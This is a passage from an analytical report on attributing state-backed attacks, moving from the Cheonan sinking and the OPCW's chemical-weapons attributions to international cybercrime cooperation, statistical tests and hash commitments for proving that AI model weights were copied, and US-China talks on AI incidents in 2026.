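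The South Korean newspaper The Hankyoreh then printed what it said were the team's conclusions (*Hankyoreh special*, 2010). In its account, the Russians agreed that an underwater explosion outside the hull had sunk the ship, but thought a mine was more likely than a torpedo. They noted that the ship's last video footage stopped nearly five minutes before the official time of the explosion, and that a sailor had telephoned about injuries even earlier. They accepted that the torpedo might be North Korean, but judged by eye that it had been in the water for six months or more. They also believed that the ship had touched the seabed and caught a fishing net in one propeller before the blast.

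South Korean officials disputed the story, saying that Russia was still reviewing the evidence, and the Russian embassy would not vouch for the document. If the document is genuine, it is far more useful than a request for "complete" facts, because it identifies specific weaknesses that could be investigated. For instance, seismic and infrasound sensors recorded the blast, so its time can be checked without relying on the ship's cameras. Laboratory tests could assess the corrosion better than a visual guess. *Rush to Judgment*, by academic critics, also listed inconsistencies and called for a new investigation. The inspection seems to have narrowed the disagreement but not ended it, and because Moscow published nothing, the South Korean investigators had no official Russian objections to answer.

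Seoul also invited Chinese inspectors. By 1 June it had received no reply, Na's diplomatic sources said, although it had given Beijing the full results. Three weeks later Qin Gang, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that China "doesn't have the first-hand information", according to Xinhua's *China seriously studies ROK ship sinking* (2010). Unless Seoul had withdrawn the invitation, China lacked that information partly because it had not sent inspectors. It had reportedly proposed a joint inquiry with the United States and both Koreas instead. That would have made North Korea, the main suspect, one of the investigators, but it would also have made it harder for China to distance itself from the findings.

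### A statement that names nobody

On 8 July 2010, the five permanent members of the Security Council agreed a text on the sinking of the South Korean naval ship *Cheonan*, after months of South Korean efforts to win China over, according to Lynch's *Security Council Draft Statement Condemns Sinking of S. Korean Vessel, Skirts Blame* (2010). The United Nations' *Security Council Condemns Attack on Republic of Korea Naval Ship 'Cheonan'* (2010) gives the full statement, which condemns "the attack which led to the sinking" and calls for peaceful measures against "those responsible". The statement expresses deep concern "in view of" the finding against North Korea, then notes North Korea's denial.

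Washington and Beijing promptly read the Security Council's statement on the sinking of the Cheonan in different ways. The White House's *Statement on the UN Security Council Presidential Statement on the Cheonan* called it an endorsement of the finding that North Korea was responsible. Xinhua's *China calls for early 'flipover' of ROK warship sinking case* (2010) reported that Qin pointed out that the Council had noted both the finding and North Korea's denial, and urged everyone to "flip over the page". Qin's reading is closer to the statement's wording. However, China and Russia had accepted the word "attack", which is hard to reconcile with the Russian experts' apparent suspicion that a stray mine was the cause.

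The statement imposed no sanctions. South Korea had already cut most of its trade with the North in May, without waiting for other countries to agree.

### Chemical weapons and a power to name culprits

China and Russia once agreed in advance to let international investigators name a guilty government. In August 2015 the Security Council created a Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify "to the greatest extent feasible" whoever was behind chemical attacks in Syria's civil war (United Nations, *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution 2235 (2015)*, 2015). Both countries were among the 15 members that voted in favour (UN Security Council meeting record, 2015). The UN ran the mechanism with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning such weapons.

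The Joint Investigative Mechanism blamed Islamic State for using mustard gas, and the Syrian government, Russia's ally, for using chlorine and sarin. Russia let the Security Council renew the mechanism in 2016, after it had first blamed Syria. The stakes were higher by October 2017, because the investigators were about to report on a sarin attack over which the United States had already bombed a Syrian air base. Russia vetoed another renewal that month while China abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*. A second Russian veto in November ended the mechanism. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe* explains that Moscow rejected the mechanism's findings and demanded substantial reform.

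Britain then took the question to the OPCW, where no country has a veto. The OPCW could determine that a chemical weapon had been used, but not who had used it. In June 2018 its members voted 82 to 24 to let it assign blame, more than the required two-thirds, according to DW's *OPCW can now assign blame for chemical attacks* (2018). China and Russia had voted against even the session's agenda, according to the official record (OPCW, 2018). That November the members rejected a Russian and Chinese counter-proposal by 82 votes to 30, according to *Syria chemical attacks* (2018). A Russian official called the organisation a leaking "Titanic", according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Envoy*.

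The resulting Investigation and Identification Team draws its staff from all five of the watchdog's regional groups. Its standard of proof is "reasonable grounds", which it explains as "a sufficient and reliable body of information". This is lower than a criminal court's standard, and the team establishes facts without deciding legal guilt. It cannot compel a government to hand over evidence.

The team's fifth report (OPCW, 2026) concerns a chlorine cylinder that fell on the Syrian town of Kafr Zeita in October 2016 and injured 35 named people. The team reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements, and obtained results for 13 samples. It also commissioned tests of the corrosion, paint and brass valve on the cylinder's remains, which the OPCW had stored since 2017. The team used the chemical results to examine whether somebody had staged the scene, much as Kaspersky's analysts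 had tested the planted header in Olympic Destroyer. It concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinder.

In four of its five reports, the team attributed a total of six attacks to the forces of Bashar al-Assad, Syria's president until December 2024, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights. In the other report, it blamed Islamic State.

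These findings slowly led to action against Syria. In July 2020, three months after the first report, the watchdog's executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities it had hidden. Syria did not comply. The Arms Control Association's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* reports that in April 2021 the members voted 87 to 15, over Chinese and Russian opposition, to suspend Syria's rights to vote and hold office in the organization. The members could take away little else on their own.

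The investigators got into Syria only after Assad fell. Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* reports that the new government gave them full access and that the watchdog's executive council restored Syria's rights by consensus in July 2026, although 19 of 26 questions about its chemical programme remained open. By May 2026 Syria had also detained 18 people suspected of working on the programme. In a letter to the watchdog, Russia accused Britain of planning to destroy and fabricate evidence, according to *Syria arrests 18 chemical weapons suspects as Russia mocks renewed investigation efforts* (2026). Years of international findings had not persuaded Russia, but they had allowed a majority of states to act without its agreement.

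### Proposals for a hacking investigator

No treaty body for hacking lets its members outvote an objector in this way, and the UN's cyber talks work by consensus. Microsoft and the American research organisation RAND have both proposed ways around this problem.

In February 2017 Microsoft's Brad Smith called for an independent organisation that would investigate cyberattacks by states and publish the evidence. His essay *The Need for a Digital Geneva Convention* modelled it on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new body would bring together technical experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society.

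Later that year, RAND's *Stateless Attribution*, written by John Davis and colleagues and sponsored by Microsoft, proposed a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium of technical, legal and policy specialists from companies, universities and research institutes. Governments would have no formal representation, because their presence might bias the findings or restrict what the consortium could publish. The consortium would investigate major attacks when a victim asked and cooperated, and publish its methods and findings so that others could review them.

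The comparison with nuclear inspections makes Microsoft's proposal look more workable than it is. Nuclear inspectors visit declared sites under agreements that governments have signed, whereas an investigator of hacking would have to ask for logs from companies and states that might have good reason to refuse. Including government experts could bring in more evidence, but it would also involve officials with allies to protect. RAND's proposed consortium avoids that problem by excluding governments. Without their intercepts and informants, it could often identify a group of hackers but would struggle to show who gave the order. It would also depend on victims coming forward, and many companies would rather keep a break-in quiet.

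Choosing members would also be awkward. Including people from Kaspersky and Qihoo 360 would help a consortium persuade Moscow and Beijing. But Washington has banned sales of Kaspersky's software and restricted exports to Qihoo 360, and both firms need to stay on good terms with their own governments. American security companies also sell to American agencies. A body conceived and partly funded by Microsoft would be easy for Moscow to dismiss as another Western club.

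Eichensehr, the law professor who wants legal standards for public accusations, puts more weight on the evidence than on the institution. Her standard would require enough evidence for others to cross-check the accusation. Its advantage is that a single government could start applying it with its next accusation, though the US and British governments reject any such duty. Neither Microsoft's proposed organisation nor RAND's proposed consortium has been set up.

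### Whom to call

The UN already has a more modest arrangement, a directory of contact points that more than a hundred governments have joined. The UN secretariat regularly sends test messages to check that someone answers. Taking part is voluntary, and a government that receives a request doesn't have to hand over anything.

An open line between governments helps investigators mainly because it is fast, and companies routinely delete the records that show who used a server. An early message can at least let another country know which records matter. But when Washington used a crisis line to Moscow in October 2016 to complain about election hacking, Russia went on denying it.

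### What the cybercrime convention requires

A government that needs evidence for court will want a more formal arrangement. The United States, Britain and Japan belong to the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime that China and Russia never joined. Russia campaigned for a UN alternative, and the General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024.

China, Russia, Britain, Australia and the European Union were among the first to sign the convention in Hanoi in October 2025. The United States did not sign there. Human rights groups and technology companies, including Microsoft, had warned that governments could use the convention to pursue critics abroad. Signing does not bind a state to its terms. The convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, and the UN's online treaty register has the current count of signatures and ratifications.

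The convention requires states to criminalize acts such as breaking into computers and to help one another investigate them. They must also share electronic evidence of other serious crimes, meaning those with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Each state names a contact who is available around the clock. One state can ask another to preserve data before it is lost, then make a formal request for it.

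The state that receives the formal request may refuse if:

- the request does not follow the convention's rules;
- helping would be likely to harm its "sovereignty, security, ordre public or other essential interests";
- its own law would forbid the same step in a similar domestic case;
- the act is not a crime in both countries;
- it has substantial grounds to believe that the real aim is to punish someone for their religion, nationality or political opinions, for example.

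A state that refuses a request has to give reasons, and it cannot cite bank secrecy. But it can cite its "essential interests", a term broad enough to cover almost any case that would embarrass an ally, and it is the first judge of what those interests are.

### Evidence of a crime and blame for a state

A request under the convention has to describe the facts, the investigation and the help wanted, but need not say that a government ordered the crime. In a case like Sony's, prosecutors could use such a treaty to ask who had rented the Chinese internet address that the studio's computers contacted. Chinese police could then supply the customer's name, payment details and login times.

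Both governments might accept those records as genuine and still disagree about whether Pyongyang ordered the attack. The convention has no procedure for settling that question. It covers crimes by people and companies and leaves the responsibility of states to other parts of international law.

Russia and the United States have cooperated against a hacking gang before, without either government having to admit or prove that a state was behind it. In January 2022 the FSB arrested 14 suspected members of REvil, a gang that locked companies' files and demanded payment. The FSB said it had acted on information from American authorities, and American officials welcomed the arrests. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and Moscow later said that Washington had closed the channel the two sides had used.

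## What could be proved about stolen AI weights

In the hacks blamed on North Korea, the evidence pointing to Pyongyang was the hardest for outsiders to check. A theft of AI model weights would raise the same difficulty. But if a suspected copy of the model turned up, specialists from any country could test whether it was a copy without needing American intelligence.

An accusation of theft would combine three claims: somebody took the weights, a model found elsewhere is a copy of them, and a particular state was responsible. Evidence for the first would come mainly from the company that lost the weights, such as logs showing who opened the files and an unexplained transfer of data out of its network, and outsiders would have to trust those logs. Evidence for the second would come only from comparing the two models. Evidence for the third would be the usual mix of servers, accounts, reused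 code and secret intercepts.

Testers still need access to a suspected copy. North Korea might keep a stolen model on its own computers, where it could help plan the next bank theft, and never give outsiders access to it. Copied weights also leave no public trail, unlike stolen cryptocurrency, which anyone can follow on a public ledger.

### Comparing two sets of weights

A language model consists of layers of simple processing units, and most of its weights are the strengths of the connections between them. The weights start at random values and change gradually during training, but the finished weights still depend on where they started. Two companies could train the same design on the same text from different starting points and get models that answer alike but have very different weights.

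*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to test the assumption, or null hypothesis, that two models began from independent random weights. Rejecting it means that one model comes from the other, or that both have a common ancestor.

The basic version relies on the arbitrary order of the units within a layer. If someone swaps unit 5 with unit 900, along with all their connections, the model gives exactly the same answers. An unrelated model's unit 5 is therefore no more likely to resemble the original's unit 5 than the original's unit 900. A copy's unit 5 does resemble the original's unit 5, and usually still does after further training.

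Suppose a tester scores how closely a suspect model matches the original, unit by unit. The tester then rearranges the original's units at random and scores the match again, 999 times. That makes 1,000 scores, one from the real order and 999 from random ones. If the models are unrelated, the real order is no likelier than any other to come top, so it does so one time in 1,000. If the real match beats all 999 random rearrangements, the p-value is therefore 1 in 1,000. A p-value is the probability of getting a match at least this good if the null hypothesis is true. The general rule is:

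p-value = (1 + rearrangements that match at least as well) ÷ (1 + all rearrangements)

If four of the 999 had matched as well as the real order or better, the p-value would be 5 in 1,000.

A tester who compared a stolen model with 10,000 unrelated ones, and flagged every p-value of 1 in 1,000 or less, should expect about ten false alarms. A p-value of 1 in 1,000 therefore does not mean that the suspect has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being innocent.

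Zhu and colleagues ran their tests on 21 public models of the same design, which make 210 pairs. With 99 rearrangements, the p-value cannot fall below 0.01. They got that minimum when they compared Llama 2, a model published by the American company Meta, with four models derived from it. Comparisons with four unrelated models gave p-values between 0.26 and 0.98. A faster method does not have this limit. It pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and checks whether the pairing reproduces the original order. For the four models derived from Llama 2, it gave p-values with more than 300 zeros after the decimal point, too small for the computer's usual number format.

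The tests picked out all 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, had gone through further training that was more than a third as long as Llama 2's own. The p-values are too small for chance to be a serious explanation for a match. The remaining doubt is whether somebody tested the wrong files or lied about the result.

The researchers also checked for false alarms by training two nearly identical models on the same text from different random starts. They ran four tests at each of four stages of training. The lowest of the sixteen p-values was 0.027, which is unremarkable for that many tests.

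A thief could easily defeat the basic test by shuffling the copy's units, which leaves its answers unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore devised a version that is harder to defeat. Each layer of these models computes two sets of signals, and anyone who reorders one set apparently has to reorder the other in the same way or break the model. The tester matches the two models' units once with each set of signals and checks whether the two matchings agree. If one model is a copy of the other, they should agree even after shuffling. This version lacks the mathematical guarantee of the basic one, but it gave values close to zero for all the related pairs and a spread that looked like chance for the 141 unrelated pairs. It also worked after the researchers replaced and retrained any one of 32 blocks in a derived model.

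The researchers admit that nobody can list every possible disguise, and they found some that fool an earlier team's test. A state that had stolen a valuable model would have the resources to try many more. The experiments also used models with about 1 to 70 billion weights, far smaller than the best models of 2026.

### When only the answers are available

Investigators can compare two models' weights only if they have both sets, and a thief might keep the stolen file private while letting people use the model over the internet.

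*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test for that case. Developers can put their training text in random order, and models tend to memorise best the text they see late in training. The tester uses prompts to estimate how much probability the suspect model gives to passages from the original model's training text, then checks whether later passages score higher. If the suspect was developed independently of the original, the order should make no difference. In experiments on more than 40 models derived from two open families, Pythia and OLMo, the p-value was about 1 in 100 million or lower in all but six cases. The tester needs the original training text and its order, which a company may guard almost as closely as the weights.

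Even a strong result of this kind does not quite prove that somebody copied the weights. It is evidence against the null hypothesis that the suspect model is independent of the original's training run, but a model trained on the original's answers is not independent of that run either. Those answers could, in principle, carry traces of the training order.

*Stemma* (2026) requires the original model's internal scores for possible next words, but only ordinary text from the suspect model. The method assumes that whoever runs the suspect model does not filter or alter its replies to the test questions, but a thief who expected a test would have good reason to do so. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises many answer-based methods for relying on rules of thumb that lack statistical guarantees and are unreliable when the stakes are high. It also describes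 how developers can give a model a hidden identifying feature that appears only under certain conditions, such as in response to a secret prompt.

Similar answers alone are poor evidence that a model's weights were stolen. When Zhu and colleagues compared models by their outputs, CodeLlama, which Meta built from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 than two unrelated models did. A company can also make its model's answers resemble a rival's without using the rival's weights, by training the model on the rival's answers, which is called distillation. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent, so their tests should not flag it.

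### Why a match does not prove theft

Zhu and colleagues confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, came from Llama 2. Meta had published Llama 2 for others to build on, so the match was not evidence of theft from Meta. Nor was it evidence of who leaked Miqu. Two rival companies' models might also match innocently, because both had started from the same public model.

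A match also does not show which model came first. A dishonest company could download a Chinese laboratory's public model, train it a little further and present the result as its own secret original. The two would match, and the laboratory would look like the thief. The basic test's guarantee holds whatever the suspect's makers did, so a company that trained its original honestly can rely on a match. Beijing could not rely on one without taking the company's word for how it had trained the original.

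This would be equivalent to the forged header in Olympic Destroyer. Developers have an easy defence that Olympic Destroyer's investigators lacked, but it only works if they use it before the theft.

### Checking without handing over the weights

A company can use a cryptographic commitment to show that it did not fake its original weights from somebody else's later model. It runs its weights through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Nobody can work out the weights from the string or feasibly make a different file that produces it. If the company later shows the weights to an examiner, the examiner can confirm that the company already had them when it published the string. If that was before the other model existed, the company cannot have made its weights from that model.

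A commitment proves only that the developer had the weights by a certain date, so an honest developer would have to commit before a thief could. Developers should also commit to the order of their training text and to any secret prompts, because a company that chose these after studying the suspect's answers could fake a match. If the thief has not altered the file, its hash will match the published one, and investigators won't need statistical tests.

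The examiner could be a neutral laboratory that both governments accept. The company and whoever held the suspect model would each give the laboratory their weights, and it would publish only the result. Both would have to trust the laboratory to run the test honestly, and the company would also have to trust it to keep the weights secure. A laboratory that held several countries' best models would be an obvious target for hackers. The holder of the suspect model might also submit a different one, so the laboratory would need to check that the submitted model gave the same answers as the one in use.

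With a sealed comparison, the two sides would rely somewhat less on people and more on equipment. Experts from both sides would inspect an offline computer and the test program, load their files, read off one number and destroy the drives. But China and the United States might not trust each other's chips. Cryptographers have also developed ways for two parties to compute a result from their secrets without revealing them to each other. Applying these methods to hundreds of billions of weights would probably be slow and expensive.

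Disclosing a single layer may be more practical. Zhu and colleagues' tests produce a value for each layer and then combine the values, and nobody can run a language model from one layer. If a company had committed to every layer separately, a rival government's experts could choose which one to see, confirm that it matched the commitment, and run the test on their own computers. They would also need the suspect's weights, but they would not have to trust a laboratory or the FBI. The company might refuse because the layer would reveal something about its design.

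### How much proof each action needs

Governments can take some action without proving all three claims, but the more harm a mistake would cause, the more proof they should want.

| Action | What somebody has to show | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Warn other developers and governments | Good reason to think that weights have leaked | Some wasted work |
| Preserve a server's records | A plausible link between the server and the leak | Small |
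| Delete a found copy | That the model is a copy and its holder had no right to it | An innocent developer loses a model, unless someone kept a backup |
| Prosecute a person | Who took the weights or knowingly received them | Somebody may go to prison |
| Impose sanctions on a state | That the state ordered the theft or knowingly allowed it | A diplomatic conflict that is hard to undo |

The company's logs or a match could be enough to justify a warning. Investigators who found a copy on a rented server could also cite it as grounds for requesting the renter's records under the UN cybercrime convention. The Binance theft is a precedent for acting early, since companies froze stolen coins before the US government accused anyone.

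Governments could agree in advance on the threshold of proof for deleting a suspect model. They might require a p-value below one in a billion on a published test, and a commitment older than the suspect model. The holder would have a chance to show a licence or a common ancestor. Investigators would keep a sealed backup as evidence and in case they were wrong. This threshold would be far more definite than Hua Chunying's request for "complete" facts or the UN experts' word "substantiated". Deletion would not remove any copies that nobody had found.

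Being certain that a model is a copy does not strengthen the case against a state. Suppose experts are practically sure that a model on a server in a third country is a copy, while analysts think it 70 percent likely that North Korea stole the original. The case for sanctions on North Korea still rests on that 70 percent, however small the p-value from the test for copying. Whoever put the model on the server may have bought it from the thief or downloaded it from a forum.

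### Washington's accusations concern answers

The main American accusations against Chinese AI companies in 2026 have been about distillation. On 23 April a White House memo accused China of stealing American laboratories' intellectual property on an industrial scale. According to Reuters' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models* (2026), the charge seemed to rest on companies' suspicions that Chinese users had collected answers from the companies' models through thousands of fake accounts.

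In September the NSA, the FBI and the American cyber security agency CISA issued an advisory accusing six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of the same practice (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*).

Mao Ning answered the accusations against Chinese companies for the foreign ministry on 9 September. She said she had not read the specific reports, but she still urged Washington to "refrain from making unfounded accusations against China", according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026). Two months later, she said only that China was "not aware" of the Binance theft attributed to North Korea, without calling that accusation unfounded.

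The Commerce Ministry's reply the same day was much longer. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that a spokesperson called the accusations "groundless and without legal basis", accused Washington of politicising a normal technical matter, and deflected by saying that some American firms had themselves distilled Chinese models. The spokesperson threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, but also offered "constructive and professional discussions".

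The ministry mainly argued that distillation is legitimate, and no provenance test can settle whether it is. Two governments could agree on exactly what a company had done and still disagree about whether it was wrong. But nobody could plausibly defend copying a secret file of weights as an ordinary way for models to learn from one another.

The White House calls distillation "stealing", which blurs the distinction between copying a model's weights and imitating its answers. If Washington asked China to help delete a stolen model, Chinese officials might reasonably wonder which it meant. Comparing the weights could reassure them, since it should clear a company that had only distilled of copying weights. That gives Beijing a reason to want such tests. American officials also have a reason to say precisely what they are alleging.

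### What the two governments have discussed

*US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) cites two sources who described the planned talks as the first official ones in Trump's second term devoted only to AI. Asia Times (2026) reported that intellectual property and the risks of advanced models were due to come up when Trump hosted Xi Jinping later that month. It also reported that Chinese commentators said Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race.

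After the visit, both governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) has three sentences on AI and does not mention stolen models or keeping AI away from terrorists, criminals or other rogue actors. No official text found so far from the talks addresses rogue actors.

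Before another meeting in November, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said that the United States and China would share testing methods and set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The theft of model weights could easily count as a serious incident. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing public on what either side must report, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. It is also unclear whether the November meeting took place.

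Xi told Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI at the same summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In an interview the next day, Bessent said that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and he spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in attacks, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported.

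On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. It would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Burnham was concerned about loss of control and warned that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months", as CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported. These subjects do not include theft of weights, but negotiators could add it under incident reporting, and a provenance test is a kind of independent check.

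The United States, China and Russia all belong to the G20, so the compact could bring in Russia, which has no part in the US-China talks. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain is pursuing the compact before any AI law of its own. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which draws on Politico's reporting, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a very tight timetable as obstacles.

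### Could shared interests outweigh the quarrel?

American and Chinese companies both have valuable model weights, and neither government can be sure that a thief would steal only from the other country. The MSMT says that Konni, a North Korean group, has spied on Russian officials. Such a group might also steal from a Russian AI laboratory.

The two governments can cooperate on particular crimes even when they disagree about much else. China's foreign ministry said in September that joint work on drug cases had led to dozens of arrests in the two countries. Removing a stolen model could work in much the same way, with technical evidence and a specific request. Beijing could help delete a copy without saying that North Korea had stolen it, just as it condemned hacking in 2014 without naming a hacker.

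Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, has said that cooperation might begin with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, EconoTimes reported. Zhu and colleagues have published their code, so American and Chinese specialists could start such an exchange by running it on public models whose history is known. If they got the same results, they would have agreed on a method before either side had anything to hide.

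However, Chinese officials have dismissed a technical accusation as political within a day. A request about stolen weights would come during the dispute over distillation and soon after new American restrictions on selling AI chips to China, so Beijing could see it as another attempt to hold back Chinese companies. If the stolen copy turned up at a Chinese company, officials would have strong reasons to protect the company. If North Korean hackers had moved the copy through Chinese networks, China would again face the embarrassment that may have shaped its response to the Sony hack.

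The shared interest may also be weaker than it looks. A stolen American model that was better than anything in China could be very valuable to Chinese developers, and some officials might be reluctant to have it deleted. American companies may prefer to keep a theft secret, and Trump's objection to global rules could extend to a binding duty to report one.

The United States and China have had difficulty even bringing the right people together. When they met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Political officials could negotiate what should happen after a match was found, but both sides would need specialists to agree that the weights matched.

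The political objections are strongest on the question of which state was responsible, which is also where the proof is weakest. They have less force against a request to delete a copy that Chinese specialists have tested themselves, and a refusal would then be harder to blame on missing evidence. Developers can prepare for such a request without waiting for either government by publishing a hash of each new model, which costs almost nothing. A company that starts only after a theft will struggle to show that its model came first.
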